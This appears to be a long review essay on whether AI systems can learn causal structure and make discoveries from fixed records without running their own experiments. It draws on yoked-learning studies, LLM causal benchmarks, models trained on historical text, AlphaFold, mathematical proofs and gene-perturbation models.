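In the best-known yoked experiment, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanism moved the other in the same way, so both saw much the same scenes. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface with a shallow drop visible under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, but the passengers showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that animals learn to guide their movements by sight only if they move themselves.

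The passenger kittens may have been bored. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues had some passenger kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and these kittens did learn to tell deep from shallow. In an earlier follow-up, published in 1970, Hein's group had let each kitten see through one eye while walking and through the other while riding. The kittens later avoided the cliff when using the eye they had walked with, but not when using the other. This shows that riding hadn't made them generally timid or clumsy, though they may still have paid less attention while riding. Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result.

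Held also tested adults who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. They adapted if they moved themselves, but not if someone else moved them. Several other teams found that people could adapt when someone else moved them, and a few found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s most psychologists in the field thought that moving oneself helped but wasn't essential.

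Even if the original result is right, it has little bearing on an oracle, because the two kittens received different data. Both saw the scenes, but only the walker could match each change in the scene to a step it had just taken. The passenger was like a student whose copy of the notebook lists the results but not the chemicals. The kittens were also learning to steer their own bodies. In another of Held's experiments, people wearing prisms adapted when they walked but not when they drove themselves around in a wheelchair, although they controlled their movements both times. They seem to have been learning how their own walking changed what they saw, which they couldn't have learned from a record of someone else's walking.

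### People who choose and people who watch

David Lagnado and Steven Sloman (2004) studied a task closer to science. People learned about a causal chain, in which one event tended to cause a second, which tended to cause a third, and then tried to pick the causal model that had produced the data. Those who intervened picked the right model more often than those who only watched. Further experiments showed that better data didn't explain the difference, and the last one suggested that timing did. People who set a variable and then see others change can take their own action as the likely cause.

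A record can supply that clue if it states what someone did. In the two-coin example from the first section, the entry "X=1, Y=1" is evidence for model A, in which X causes Y, only if the record also states that someone forced X to 1. The person who forces a coin always knows this, but a careless writer might leave it out of the record.

In a study by Douglas Markant and Todd Gureckis (2014), people learned to sort shapes into two categories. Some chose which shapes to have labelled, while yoked partners saw the same shapes in the same order. The choosers did better than their partners when the category depended on one feature, such as size, but this advantage largely disappeared when it depended on a combination of two features. Greater attention among the choosers does not easily explain this result, since attention should help with both kinds of rule.

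Markant and Gureckis argue that people choose examples to test the hypothesis they have in mind, which may differ from their partner's. Suppose a chooser thinks that every shape wider than 60 millimetres belongs to the first category, and asks about one that is 55 millimetres wide. If that shape is also in the first category, the chooser knows that the boundary is lower. But a partner who suspects that the category depends on the angle of a line inside the shape has no reason to change that guess if the label happens to fit it. People would lose less by learning from someone else's choices if they could keep every hypothesis in mind at once.

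In a 2006 study of causal learning, David Sobel and Tamar Kushnir also found that people learned more from their own interventions than from watching someone else's. But the disadvantage of watching was smaller when people could more easily see the reasoning behind the choices. Publishing the reason for each experiment along with its result may therefore be an easy way to help a reader.

### Game players that learn from another's games

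In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a version of the kitten experiment on neural networks. They trained pairs of networks to play Atari video games. The networks in each pair had the same design and learned from the same examples in the same order, but only one of them played. The other generally failed to learn to play well, except in the easiest games. After 100 million steps of play, the two networks preferred different moves in more than three-quarters of situations, averaged over 57 games.

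The networks learn to estimate how many points each possible move will lead to. Suppose dodging left is worth 10 points and dodging right is worth 3, but both networks estimate 12 for dodging right. The active network goes right, scores badly and lowers its estimate. From then on it mostly goes left, so the shared records contain few dodges to the right. The passive network started from different random settings, so it may be wrong about other moves that the active network rarely makes. The records don't correct those mistakes, which show up only when the passive network plays.

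Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a trained player, stopped the original from learning, and let the copy keep learning from the original's games. The copy started out as good as the original but quickly got worse in all but the easiest games. In another test, the gap narrowed considerably when 10% to 20% of the second network's data came from its own games, and closed at 50%.

This is strong evidence that acting helps this kind of learner, but the researchers attribute the failure to narrow data combined with a network that makes poor estimates for moves that are rare in that data. When the active player made more random moves, the passive one did better relative to it. With enough data, a learner could avoid the problem entirely by keeping a separate entry for every move in every situation instead of generalising with a network.

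Passive training worked better for the agent described in the first section, which Lampinen and colleagues taught to experiment by having it imitate an expert. A harder version of their test had ten variables, but only five mattered in each problem, and a signal marked those five. The expert experimented only on the marked variables. After imitating it, the agent did the same with combinations it had never seen marked, and then used what it found. The team also found that a language model trained only to predict text could apply an experimental strategy to new problems after reading a few worked examples that included explanations.

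The results probably differ because the records in the imitation study came from an expert that tested every relevant variable in a wide variety of systems, while the Atari records came from a player that mostly repeated the moves it already thought best. An agent trained on the expert's records still needs results from each new system it meets, though someone else could run the experiments it chooses.

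### Good predictions from half a causal graph

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find causes in a simulated laboratory of imaginary crystals. Each crystal has properties such as temperature and radiation, and a resonant frequency. Hidden equations link these, and the program draws new equations at random for each problem, so no model can have read the answer. The model receives some earlier measurements and can adjust the properties of one crystal. It then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal, whose other properties it can see, and state the full causal graph.

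The graph score combines precision (the share of proposed arrows that are correct) and recall (the share of true arrows that the model proposes).

Graph score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect graph scores 1. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning set to high, on problems with six variables. (The scores are averages over many problems, so they don't follow exactly from the averages beside them.)

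| Data | Correct predictions | Graph score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 observations | 90% | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 20 observations | 92% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 5 observations and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

With 20 observations, the model predicted well but found less than a third of the causal arrows. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can predict well without understanding causes. That can happen, but the missing arrows don't show that this model misunderstood anything. Every arrow it proposed was right, and it found all the arrows that pointed to frequency, the only ones it needed for the prediction. (The instructions had stated that frequency was always an effect.) The missing arrows all ran between the other properties, and quadrupling the observations didn't reveal any more of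 them. That is what one would expect if observation alone couldn't determine their directions, in which case a careful scientist with the same data might have left them out too.

Interventions can settle those directions. Suppose raising a crystal's radiation by 10 units raises its temperature by 20 and its frequency by 60, while raising its temperature by 10 raises its frequency by 30 and leaves its radiation unchanged. Radiation must affect temperature, not the other way round. The 20-unit rise in temperature accounts for the whole 60-unit rise in frequency, so radiation has no direct effect on frequency.

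When the model could combine observations with its own interventions, it found 78% of the arrows. Its prediction accuracy fell from 92% to 80%, but that is a difference of only six problems out of 50, each attempted once, and may be due to chance.

In the row for interventions alone, two-thirds of the arrows GPT-5.2 proposed were wrong, even though it had 20 interventions. This shows a real weakness, because if a learner can adjust all five of the other properties, and the equations are linear and free of noise, one initial reading and one intervention on each property are enough to work out every arrow.

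Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a ready-made series of interventions, chosen to rule out all but a few causal graphs. With four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graph score fell from 0.79 to 0.73. With six variables, accuracy rose from 24% to 44%, and the graph score fell from 0.63 to 0.57. The researchers conclude that records of interventions can't replace an agent's own choice of experiments.

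I don't think the result supports so strong a conclusion. The graph score fell by much less than accuracy rose. The ready-made interventions also differed from the ones the model would have chosen. A yoked test would remove this difference by giving one copy of GPT-5-mini the exact interventions that another copy had picked.

Other results suggest that the model's main problem was how it used its data. GPT-5-mini usually stopped with about half of its interventions unused, whether or not it succeeded. When it failed, its final theory often contradicted measurements it had already made. Asking it to check its theory against its data once before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%. An oracle could make the same check on records it had only read.

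### Using another model's questions

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, ran a yoked test on a language model. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, three kinds of hidden rule to work out: short computer programs that transform lists of numbers, rules for making strings of letters, and an equation for how much a shopper values different baskets of goods. The model either received random examples or started with ten and then asked up to 50 questions of its own.

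One of the string rules allows any number of As, followed by the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. The random examples were all valid strings, such as AABBCCCC. A model that can submit queries can also test ABBBCCCC and learn that it is invalid.

GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten random examples. A program that used Bayesian inference, which weighs every hypothesis by how well it fits the data, kept improving as it saw more. GPT-4o did keep improving when it could ask its own questions. When the researchers then showed it a record of those questions and answers, it did worse on all three kinds of rule than when it had asked the questions itself. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, did about as well with GPT-4o's questions and answers as with random examples, or slightly better, but worse than when it asked its own questions.

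This looks like the human pattern, a comparison Geng and colleagues also make. The Bayesian program, too, didn't consistently learn more from GPT-4o's questions than from random examples. So the questions weren't especially informative in themselves, and much of their value to GPT-4o must have come from how they fitted into its own work on the problem.

But the yoked test removed more than the choice. While GPT-4o was asking questions, it stopped after every five to write an analysis of what it had learned so far, and the yoked condition left these analyses out. Another of the team's experiments shows how much they can matter. All the versions in this table chose their own questions:

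| Hidden rule | Score without written analysis | Score with written analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 43.4 | 50.8 |
| Strings of letters | 24.1 | 34.7 |
| Equation | 34.8 | 38.0 |

Some of the advantage of choosing may therefore come from stopping to think. To test this, researchers could show the receiving model five results at a time and ask it to write its own analysis after each batch. They could also show it the first model's analyses, much as Sobel and Kushnir made a chooser's reasoning easier to follow.

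### Experiments without explanations

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 language models could explain the results of experiments they ran themselves, which they should do well if acting is enough to produce understanding. Each model designed a drone by deciding how strongly to protect seven components, such as the engine and the antenna. It could send out 200 drones in up to ten batches and see how many came back. It then submitted a final design, which the researchers tested on 1,000 drones, and a report explaining why the design worked.

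The game contains traps modelled on real mistakes in science. In one, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, but the model can inspect only the drones that return. Suppose, using invented numbers, that storms break half of the antennas, and that 80% of the drones with broken antennas survive but only 40% of the others. Out of 200 drones, 80 come back with broken antennas and 40 with working ones. A designer who sees mostly broken antennas might decide to protect them. If that kept every antenna working, survival would fall from 60% to 40%, whereas it would rise to 80% if they all broke. Sending out one batch with strong antennas and another with weak ones would reveal the mistake.

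The best model's designs had an average survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. The judges, also language models, gave credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions. In about one in ten sessions on the antenna problems, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a much stronger one. One agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 70% survival before submitting the stronger antenna.

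*Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that led the study, reports that the five models with the best reports scored near the top for experimental design and near the bottom for causal reasoning. The experimental design score measured whether a report backed its conclusions with specific results, not whether the experiments were well chosen. According to Chen and colleagues, the agents often explored too little, and in 74% of sessions on the antenna problems they tried at most two settings for at least one component. In most sessions across all models, the judges found neither meaningful experiments nor any causal mechanism in the report.

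The study also allows two rough comparisons between systems that choose their own experiments and systems that are given data. When a program picked ten batches at random and a language model only analysed the results, the designs averaged 57.5% survival, compared with 59% to 68% for agents that picked their own batches. That advantage could come from better data or from the act of choosing. But in the scenarios where models could inspect only surviving drones, those that analysed supplied data and submitted a design in one step averaged 65.4%, slightly more than the 63.8% for agents that experimented. This shows that being able to experiment is of little use to a system that draws the wrong conclusions from what it sees. It doesn't show that experimenting did harm, because the two groups also had different tools and instructions.

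### What an ideal reader would lose

As the first section noted, an oracle that reads an honest report of the coin trials reaches the same odds as the person who ran them. Bayes' rule extends this to any experiment, provided the reader reasons perfectly. Let h be a hypothesis, e₁, e₂ and so on the experiments in order, and y₁, y₂ and so on their results. Bayes' rule gives the probability of h after reading the records:

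P(h given the records) is proportional to P(h) × P(y₁ given e₁ and h) × P(y₂ given e₂ and h) × …

The formula includes the action and its result, but not who acted. If the experimenter chose each experiment using only the earlier results and chance, the probability of that choice is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels out. A reader who starts with the same beliefs as the experimenter and sees the full record will therefore end with the same beliefs.

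The argument fails if the choice depended on something the reader can't see. The doctor in the first section gave a new drug to the sickest patients on the ward, and a reader who doesn't know this will underrate the drug. The argument also fails if the record leaves out results. Suppose model B is true, so that X has no effect on Y, and an experimenter runs 24 trials, forcing X=1 in each. Half of the trials give Y=1, and the experimenter publishes only those 12. A reader who takes them for the full record will multiply the odds on model A by 1.6 twelve times and end up favouring it by about 280 to 1. A reader who knows that the other 12 trials gave Y=0 will favour model B by about 210 to 1.

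The learner therefore has to know how the data were chosen and reported, which the scientific literature often leaves out. This gives people and machines that run their own experiments an advantage over readers, but better record-keeping can remove it. However good the records are, a reader still can't choose the next experiment, and being able to choose can save a great many experiments, as the previous section showed.

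The gaps between choosers and receivers in these studies come mostly from weaknesses in the learners. People tend to test one idea at a time. The Atari networks guessed badly about moves they had rarely seen, and GPT-5-mini settled on theories that its own measurements contradicted. Present systems are far from ideal reasoners, so some of them will learn more if they can choose their own data. Nothing in the evidence suggests that this has to remain true of better systems.

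The tests on language models also don't show that a system has to carry out the experiments it chooses. In the studies by Geng's and Yang's teams, the models wrote down which experiments to run, and a program ran them and sent back the results. If a technician had run the experiments instead and typed in the same numbers, the models would have received the same text.

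## What AI systems have found in fixed records

Researchers can test what an AI system can learn from reading alone by giving it a fixed body of records and seeing whether it finds anything new. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He meant this as a test of artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities. It is also relevant to whether understanding requires experiments, because Einstein reached the theory without running any new ones.

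### What a reader had in 1911

How hard the test is depends on the year. Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy retells the history in a position paper (Zahavy 2026, *LLMs can’t jump*). In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity, which led him to link gravity with acceleration. In 1912 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann began trying to describe gravity as curvature, and by 1913 Grossmann had written down an expression very close to the right one. They rejected it because they wrongly believed it didn't reproduce Newton's law when gravity is weak, a mistake that delayed the theory by two years.

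Einstein published the idea in 1907 and used it in 1911 to predict that the sun bends starlight. If a model were trained on everything through 1911, its training data would include both papers, along with special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces, so its task would be to finish a theory whose central idea was already in print. Ending the records at 1906 would make the test much stricter.

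The test could also measure what experiments add. One copy of the model could work only from the records, while another could also be given the result of any experiment of its choice that a laboratory of the time could have run. Whether both copies found the theory or only the second did, the result would be better evidence than any argument about Einstein.

### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has already tried a smaller version of the test. He trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900, hoping that it would come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla told the model about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once answered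 that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets. But most of the time it failed, producing prose that sounded like old physics without connecting the phenomena.

The one good answer is hard to interpret because Hla knew what the right answer looked like and could pick it out from the failures, which a scientist in 1900 could not have done. The old books also contained a similar idea, since Newton had argued that light consists of particles. The model did not reach general relativity even when Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in a closed lift.

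In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model of this type, called talkie, which is the largest they know of. It has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. That text covers general relativity, so talkie can't take Hassabis's test. Its makers suggest testing such models on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they haven't reported any attempt.

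Researchers tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They gave the models a few short Python programs as examples and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though results improved slowly with model size. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, one of the models, talkie, was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

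Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. Libraries misdate books, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old ones. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. The larger version can give a little information about the Second World War and the United Nations. A few leaked pages from a popular science book could spoil a test of relativity.

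*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how much later text leaked into the model's training data by testing the model on 2,344 dated historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A modern AI model helped choose the events, which biases the selection towards events that modern models can recall. Events are also easier to check for than ideas because they have dates. If a model trained on old text described space as curved, researchers would have to search its training data to find out whether the idea was already there.

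### Why small failures say little

By the usual rule of thumb, training talkie took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Models this small also failed at much easier tasks even with modern training data. GPT-3, which used over ten times as much computation as talkie, got most two-digit multiplications wrong in 2020. Its failures were a poor guide to what later language models could do.

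Old text has drawbacks as training data. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from pages transcribed by conventional scanning software as from the same pages transcribed by people. Simple cleaning of the software's transcriptions raised this to 70%. They also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well at basic language and arithmetic.

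The twin would make a useful control. If it also can't solve an unfamiliar research problem, talkie's failure is evidence about models of that size, not about the limits of old records. The supply of historical text limits how much scaling up can help. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

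Testing modern models on old discoveries does not solve this shortage, because the answers are already in their training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured the effect by asking a model with 20 billion parameters which theory in a pair of rivals was a reinterpretation of existing findings. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. With the real names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

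Researchers can also test models on discoveries published after their training ended. *InquiTree* (2026) used a pool of 30 research papers and found that every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff than on earlier ones. The later papers may also have been harder, and developers don't always disclose what a model was trained on. But the drop suggests that some of the models' apparent scientific reasoning was recall of their training data.

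*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tries to explain what lets a model get beyond its records. It focuses on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Statisticians use the same idea to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if many facts appear only once in a model's training data, the data is probably missing many others.

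The researchers trained models on data sets with different shares of these one-off facts, in materials science and the study of how cells control their genes, and counted how often the models produced the exact results that other scientists had found after the cutoff. They concluded that one-off facts are a key factor in a model's capacity for discovery. The theory was first developed to explain hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. So the same tendency to go beyond the data produces both discoveries and errors, and telling them apart requires something other than the model's fluency.

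### Whether a language model can jump

Zahavy thinks that language models lack something more basic than size, which is the ability to invent an explanation for something surprising. The paper calls this abduction and distinguishes it from induction, which finds general patterns in many cases, and deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. Zahavy accepts that AI is good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, and thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but couldn't have come up with those assumptions itself.

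The argument is that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have found almost nothing to correct in Newton's theory. Its one known failure was the drift in Mercury's orbit, which many astronomers blamed on an unseen planet they called Vulcan. Adding that planet would have been a simpler fix than replacing flat space with curved space. Einstein also could not have deduced his starting assumptions, because nothing he already accepted implied them.

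According to Zahavy, Einstein found them by imagining physical experiences, such as standing in a closed lift as it accelerates through empty space. Zahavy argues that a system that has only read text can't simulate such a scene. The proposed remedy is a simulated world in which the system could act, for example by cutting the lift's cable, and see what happens. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* notes that Zahavy credits language models with ordinary abduction, such as a doctor's choice among known diseases. The harder kind of abduction involves inventing a cause that nobody has yet described.

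A response called *LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To* gives germs, continental drift and curved spacetime as examples of such inventions. The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, largely from published evidence, including matching coastlines and similar fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. This evidence didn't convince most geologists, who accepted continental movement only in the 1960s, after new measurements of the sea floor.

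Einstein also had a contradiction between two theories to work from, in addition to prediction errors. In Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find this contradiction by reading. It had already prompted other physicists to propose new theories of gravity, and the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a consistent one before Einstein finished his. Nordström's theory predicted that Mercury's orbit would drift in the wrong direction, so Einstein's fit the astronomical tables of the time better. A machine that could propose many theories and check each against the records might have found the right one with less inspiration than Einstein needed.

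Even if Zahavy is right about language models, imagining a lift with its cable cut is not an experiment on the world, because the results of a simulation follow from what its designers put in or what the system learned from earlier data. An oracle could contain a simulator, perhaps trained on video, and run any number of these imagined experiments. Zahavy's argument is therefore about what kind of machine could make the jump, and it doesn't require the machine to act in the world.

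### Laws hidden in orbits

Zahavy cites the orbit-trained transformers of Vafa and colleagues as evidence that prediction doesn't lead to physical laws. As described in the first section, these networks predicted planets' positions well but implied a different law of gravity for each sample. The same team's experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. The team trained networks on lists of moves until their predicted next moves were almost always legal, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Their original training had rewarded them only for predicting the next move, and distinguishing between boards that allowed the same moves would have done little to improve those predictions.

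Vafa's team also ran a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the sun's pull at ten of them, without saying what those ten numbers measured, and asked for the numbers at the other 440 positions. Most of the answers were poor.

The records did contain the rule. In the researchers' published example, multiplying either of the numbers shown by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. Anyone who noticed this could calculate the missing numbers by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance. The distance differs by only about 5% between the first and last positions, but that is enough to tell rival laws apart, since the pull rises by 11% under an inverse-square law and 17% under an inverse-cube law.

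Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent Newton's forces by shortening its view of the past. But the networks with a long view, which fitted ellipses, made more accurate long-range forecasts, because fitting a whole curve averages out noise in the individual positions. A developer who kept only the most accurate network would have discarded the one that represented Newton's forces. That network didn't write out any equation, and the researchers found the forces only by searching its internal activity.

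Checking a model's forecasts against known laws can expose a model that forecasts well but gets the physics wrong. A real planet's angular momentum stays almost constant as it orbits its sun, so *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) measures how far a predicted planet's angular momentum drifts. This check works only for laws that someone has already discovered.

Some orbits don't contain enough information to identify the law that governs them. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) uses the example of a perfectly circular orbit. Newton's inverse-square law fits it exactly, and so does a law under which the sun's pull grows in proportion to distance, like that of a stretched spring. At twice the distance, the second law gives a pull eight times as strong as Newton's, but the planet always stays the same distance from the sun.

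Releasing an object somewhere else would show which law is right, but so would observing a second planet. Under the spring law, every planet takes the same time to complete an orbit, whereas under Newton's law, a planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long. Astronomers couldn't move the planets, but they didn't need to, because the solar system already contained several at different distances.

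### Proteins and genomes

AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, is probably the best-known AI system to make discoveries by learning from fixed records. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. Laboratories determined the archived structures, mostly by firing X-rays at crystals. The archive's managers estimate that determining one structure costs about $100,000, so AlphaFold learned from roughly $17 billion of experimental work.

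AlphaFold also learned from the amino-acid sequences of related proteins in different species. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together over evolution, because a mutation in one may do harm unless the other changes too. AlphaFold can use such pairs to work out which parts of the chain lie close together. Natural selection had in effect tested an enormous number of mutations, and the sequences record the ones that worked.

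The records AlphaFold learned from contain few proteins that fail to fold. DeepMind warns that it hasn't validated AlphaFold for predicting the effects of mutations, and doesn't expect it to show an unfolded protein when a single mutation would make the real one unfold. AlphaFold is superhuman at the kind of prediction for which its records contain many thousands of examples, but much less reliable when someone changes a protein in a way that evolution would have weeded out.

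In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had found a new enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing system CRISPR. The agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, a search that would have taken one agent more than two years. They needed no new data because the sequences were already in the databases. In early October, the system's function was still unknown.

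Credit for the finding is disputed. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In *The New York Times*'s *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. If people pointed the agents towards the right part of the databases, the finding is weaker evidence of what AI can notice unaided, but the evidence for the system was in the databases either way.

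In 2005 three research groups compared sequences in databases, noticed that CRISPR regions contain fragments of viral DNA, and suggested that bacteria might use the fragments as a defence. This was a good guess from records alone, but experiments were needed to confirm it in 2007. Claude's agents had found a system but, unlike the 2005 groups, had no established account of what it was for.

### Where a proof checker replaces the laboratory

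AI's most impressive discoveries without new measurements have been in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach at first, but told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that Claude was far ahead by the end.

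The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite set of numbers, lie on a certain line. Computers have confirmed this for more than ten trillion zeros, but checking more could never prove it for all of them. Mathematicians have good reason to be cautious about such evidence, because a related conjecture by Franz Mertens held for every number anyone had tested until Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved it false in 1985.

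The axioms of mathematics already implied the answer, but people lacked the reasoning that leads to it. As with AlphaProof, the feedback comes from a program that checks proofs, so everything happens inside a computer. An oracle could use a proof checker and still affect the outside world only through its answers.

These results also weaken the idea that AI can only recombine what it has read. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the orbit study, considers this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of just searching by brute force. But he says it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, and he doesn't consider it equal to Einstein's leap.

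A proof checker such as Lean can't replace experiment and observation in physics. Lean could check the calculations of how much Mercury's orbit should drift under general relativity and under Nordström's theory, but someone had to observe Mercury to find out which theory was right.

### Predicting what a gene does

Cell biology provides the most direct test of whether records can predict the results of interventions. Biologists can now turn a gene up or down in thousands of cells and measure how the activity of every other gene changes. They can't test every combination, because the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins form about 200 million pairs, so a model that could predict the effects of untested changes would be very valuable. Several teams have trained large networks on measurements from tens of millions of cells, most of them undisturbed, in the hope of predicting these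 effects.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven such models with very simple methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They used data from an experiment that turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. One of the simple methods added the two genes' separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If turning up one gene doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up another triples it, this method predicts that turning up both will raise it sixfold.

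All seven models made larger errors than a simple method that added together the separate effects of disturbing each gene. Adding can't reveal when two genes interact, but the models were no better at finding interactions than a method that always predicted no change from the undisturbed cells.

The team then had the models predict the effects of changing single genes, using genes that had not been changed in the training data. None consistently did better than a simple linear model, or than predicting the average effect of the gene changes in the training data. The linear model describes each gene with a short list of numbers, which the team took from several sources. Numbers learned from large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than random ones. Numbers learned from experiments that had changed the same genes in other cells helped considerably more, even though they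 came from much less data.

*A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) describes CausalBench, which tests how well programs can work out which genes influence which. It uses more than 200,000 measurements from cells in which researchers had turned down a gene. In the first round of tests, established methods that used these interventions did no better than methods that used only undisturbed cells, although the interventions had clearly helped in simulations.

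The researchers attribute much of this to methods that couldn't handle so many genes. They held a contest to find better ones, and the winners made much more use of the interventions. One of the best methods does little more than measure how much each gene's average activity changes when someone turns another gene down. Its score may be inflated, since one of CausalBench's main measures rewards finding pairs with large changes of this kind. Still, the experiments contained useful information that the older programs had failed to extract.

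The large networks' measured performance also depends on how researchers score them. Most genes hardly react when someone changes one other gene, so a program that always predicts the average response gets most of them nearly right. Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that common scores therefore miss real successes. Using measures that give more weight to the genes that respond, they found that several networks did better than predicting the average.

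Developers have also begun to train on far more interventions. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a model called State on more than 100 million cells that researchers had disturbed with drugs, signalling molecules or genetic changes. *Predicting cellular responses to perturbation across diverse contexts with State* (Adduri et al., 2025) reports that, on large data sets, the model was over 30% better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different disturbances. State was also trained on observational data from 167 million cells, which helped it identify which disturbances would have strong effects in cell types in which it had seen no disturbances. Observational data therefore seem useful for extending experimental results to new cell types, even if they are a poor replacement for experiments.

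### What the records already contained

The cases differ less in how clever the systems were than in how much of the answer was already in their data.

| Case | What the records contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Axioms that imply the answer | Proved, with help from a mathematician |
| CRISPR-like system | The system's DNA, though not its function | Found, with its function unknown in early October 2026 |
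| Protein shapes | About 170,000 measured examples | Predicted for more than 200 million proteins |
| Planets' orbits | Enough to determine the law of gravity | Missed by one network, represented inside another |
| General relativity in 1911 | The central idea, and evidence from Mercury | No vintage model yet comparable with today's best |
| Effects of changing two genes | Effects of each gene alone, and of some pairs | Adding the separate effects beat seven models |

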